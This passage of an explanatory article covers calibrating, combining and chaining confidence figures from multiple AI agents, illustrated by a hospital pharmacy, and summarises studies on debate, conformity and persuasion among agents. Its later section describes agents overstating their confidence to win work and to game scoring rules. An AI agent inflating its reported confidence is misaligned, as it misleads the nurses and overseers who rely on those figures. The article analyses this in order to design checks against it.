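Here p is the original figure and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Software fits a, b and k to cases with known outcomes. With a = b = 1 and k = 0, the figure stays the same. Changing k shifts all the figures up or down, while changing a or b stretches or compresses them.

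The pharmacy has to fit the correction to outcomes from its own questions because a model's overconfidence depends on what it is asked. A correction fitted to easy trivia would leave the model overconfident about obscure drugs. The pharmacy also has to fit a new correction whenever the model or the confidence prompt changes.

A nurse who follows the threshold rule and rings only about replies with confidence below 0.96 learns little about how often the others are wrong, because the pharmacy will never hear about some of those mistakes. The pharmacy should check some high-confidence replies at random. Checking one in twenty would take an average of 0.1 minutes per reply.

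### Weighting votes

One way to weight votes is by the log-odds of each agent's stated confidence p, ln(p / (1 − p)). A confidence of 0.5 gets no weight, 0.8 gets 1.39 and 0.99 gets 4.60. One agent that states 0.99 therefore outvotes three that state 0.8, whose weights add up to 4.16. If the first agent is right only 80% of the time, its vote should weigh no more than any of the others, but its overconfidence can decide the result.

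Agreement should raise confidence, but by how much depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question with confidence c₁ and c₂. If they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is:

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If two agents each report 0.9 confidence in the same claim, their combined confidence is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, assuming even prior odds and independent errors. That is above the nurse's threshold. But if both agents read the same stock count, the second adds little evidence.

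Elahi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount, which they fit to cases with known outcomes. They tested 30 pairings of open models on five sets of questions. Both models answered, read each other's reasoning and answered again. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, so the combined evidence was about two thirds as strong as it would have been if the models were independent. With that discount, two agents that are each 0.9 confident have a combined confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and the nurse should ring.

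For stated confidence, the discount reduced the calibration error of the combined figures from 0.112 to 0.063 and hardly changed their order. The order matters for deferral, in which a system passes its least confident answers to a person. The researchers tested this by removing the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. Their method scored a modest two percentage points or so higher than an ordinary debate held only when the models disagreed. The experiments covered only pairs of fairly small models and one exchange.

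### When agents see each other's confidence

Agents could also weigh each other's confidence themselves. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), each debating agent gave a reason, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Elahi and colleagues ran a version of this method on their own pairs of models. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary debate on all five sets of questions. Ordinary debate was less accurate than the better single model on four of those sets.

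*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) isolated the effect of visible confidence in teams of three or four agents working on logic puzzles, in which some characters tell the truth and others lie. Letting the agents see each other's confidence made no significant difference to accuracy. The agents' own reasoning ability mattered much more, especially when most of the team was wrong. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of the teams.

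A rise in confidence during a debate between agents doesn't show that the group has reached the right answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed debates among open models on medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, and found that agents became more confident even when their answers were wrong.

In the same study, the group overruled an initially correct minority in 13.5% of debates, while a correct minority persuaded the others in only 5.8%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several facts. Pitre and colleagues advise against using self-reported confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop. For the pharmacy, checking the shelf again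 would probably help more than adding four agents to discuss the morning count.

Several experiments suggest that models respond to the number and certainty of other agents as well as to their evidence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model faced seven peers, some of which could join it in opposing a wrong answer. Small models went along with the wrong answer 27.8% of the time without an ally and 29.2% with one. The rate fell to 3.5% only with four allies, when most peers no longer supported the wrong answer. Large models went along with it 7.1% of the time without an ally, and each ally lowered the rate. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that a model's confidence fell most when none of its peers committed to an answer. A confidence figure reported after a discussion may therefore partly reflect how sure the other agents sounded.

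One forceful agent can also mislead a judge. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one model explain a true answer neutrally while another defended a false one without admitting any doubt. A third model chose between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an eloquent but wrong agent can sometimes sway others.

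Telling agents to resist pressure is only a partial remedy. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that instructions that protected models from wrong peers also made them reject right ones. Having a model work through the question before answering helped somewhat, because the model could then check its opinion against something other than its peers' opinion. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains models to state calibrated confidence and, as a separate skill, to use the confidence other agents report, because a model may ignore or misuse even an accurate figure.

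Self-reports without numbers can have the same effect. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a simulated trading firm of twelve agents and asked the agents which component was to blame. Each agent wrote an assessment of its own work and of the other agents, then voted privately. The table shows how often the combined vote was right.

| Model | Votes cast after writing one's own assessment | Votes cast after reading everyone's |
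|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% |

The agents' data contained an odd but harmless error, and most of the assessments mentioned it. Agents voting alone usually blamed the real fault. After reading the other assessments, many also blamed the analyst connected with the harmless error, who then received as many votes as the real fault. Accuracy changed little in two other sets of tests without this distraction. Agents still became more unanimous in every set of tests, so their agreement after sharing assessments was weaker evidence that they were right than their agreement before sharing.

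A program that consults several agents should save each agent's answer and confidence before the agents see each other's. It can then recalibrate and combine those initial confidence figures, and use any later discussion to look for new evidence.

### Confidence along a chain of agents

Agents also work in sequence, each relying on the one before. Suppose five agents handle an order. They interpret the nurse's message, identify the drug, find the stock, reserve a box and brief the porter. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

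0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Nearly one order in four goes wrong along the chain, even though each of the five agents can accurately report 0.95 confidence. A receiver that reads only the last agent's record, or averages all five, sees 0.95. For the chain to reach the nurse's threshold of 0.96, each agent would have to be right about 99.2% of the time. Overconfidence also compounds along the chain. If each agent reports 0.95 but is right 90% of the time, the chain succeeds in only 59% of cases.

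Errors in real systems are rarely independent, because agents may share a model, a database or a misunderstanding. If each of the five agents succeeds on 95% of orders, the chain's success rate can range from 75%, when no two agents fail on the same order, to 95%, when all five fail on the same orders. Narrowing that range requires more information than the five individual success rates.

A chain of agents does better when their mistakes fall on the same few orders, because it succeeds only if every agent is right. A majority vote does worse, because agents that share an error can't outvote it. If three agents are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time when they are always wrong on the same orders.

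Whether the five figures can be multiplied also depends on what each one means. If 0.95 means "right, given that all the earlier steps were right", multiplying the figures gives the correct result even without independence. If it means "right on orders in general", it already includes cases where an earlier agent supplied bad input, and multiplying would count some failures twice. The confidence target should specify which meaning applies.

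Each agent should pass on the probability that all the work so far is correct, just as web caches add up the age of a page. A check partway through can then raise the chance of success. If a pharmacist checks the order after the third step and corrects every mistake, only the two remaining steps can introduce errors, and the chance of success rises from 0.77 to about 0.90.

### Agents selected for high confidence

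Suppose a hospital sends each question to whichever supplier's agent states the highest confidence, and pays that supplier for the answer. An agent that is right 80% of the time but states 95% confidence takes work from one that is right 90% of the time and states 90%, so suppliers have a reason to inflate their figures. Even a supplier that doesn't intend to deceive anyone will probably end up with an overconfident agent if it tries ten confidence prompts and keeps the one that wins the most work.

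Choosing the highest figure creates overconfidence even if nobody inflates the figures. If five agents are each right 90% of the time, and their stated figures vary randomly around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the five will average about 0.96. The program would often act on that agent's answer unchecked, although the agent is no better than the others. Models may also overrate themselves without any payment, as the title of *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) suggests.

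Scoring agents on past outcomes removes much of the benefit of overstating confidence. Once the hospital knows that an agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.95, it can read that figure as 0.80. If an agent reports 0.99 for everything, the hospital can only read each report as the agent's overall success rate, so the agent loses the questions on which higher confidence would have set it apart.

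Paying suppliers according to their Brier score would help less than it seems, because the score rewards honesty only if the supplier cares about nothing else. A supplier with a true probability of 0.80 that states 0.95 worsens its expected score by 0.15², or 0.0225. If winning the question is worth more to the supplier than that penalty, it still gains by inflating the figure.

Rewarding only the best score also gives agents a reason to overstate their confidence. Suppose two agents give the same answer, both have good grounds for a confidence of 0.80, and the next job goes to the one with the better score on this question. If both state 0.80, they tie. If one states 0.81 instead, it wins whenever the answer is right, which is 80% of the time. Scoring many questions together makes this tactic less effective.

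A payment based on the nurse's costs would work better. Suppose the supplier can mark a reply as safe to use without a check. The hospital pays the value of two minutes for each reply marked this way, and the supplier pays the value of 50 minutes if the reply is wrong. The supplier's expected gain is:

2 − 50(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 0.96, the same threshold as the nurse's, so the supplier loses money on average if it marks a less certain reply as safe. If the hospital pays slightly less than two minutes, it keeps part of the saving and the supplier has to be slightly more cautious.

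Any such scheme depends on someone observing outcomes, so the hospital would still need random checks. A supplier could also build a good record on easy questions before taking on hard ones, or rename an agent that has a poor record. The hospital can limit this by scoring different kinds of question separately and treating a new agent's figures as untested.

Claims of near-certainty are hard to test. An agent that reports 0.999 confidence but is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 replies without a mistake. When a decision requires 0.999, a few hundred past outcomes can't justify skipping the check.

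The hospital also can't tell from separate scores whether two agents fail on the same questions. Both might be right 90% of the time but miss exactly the same questions, in which case the second agent's agreement adds nothing. To find out, the hospital has to give some of its questions to both agents and record how often both get the same question wrong.
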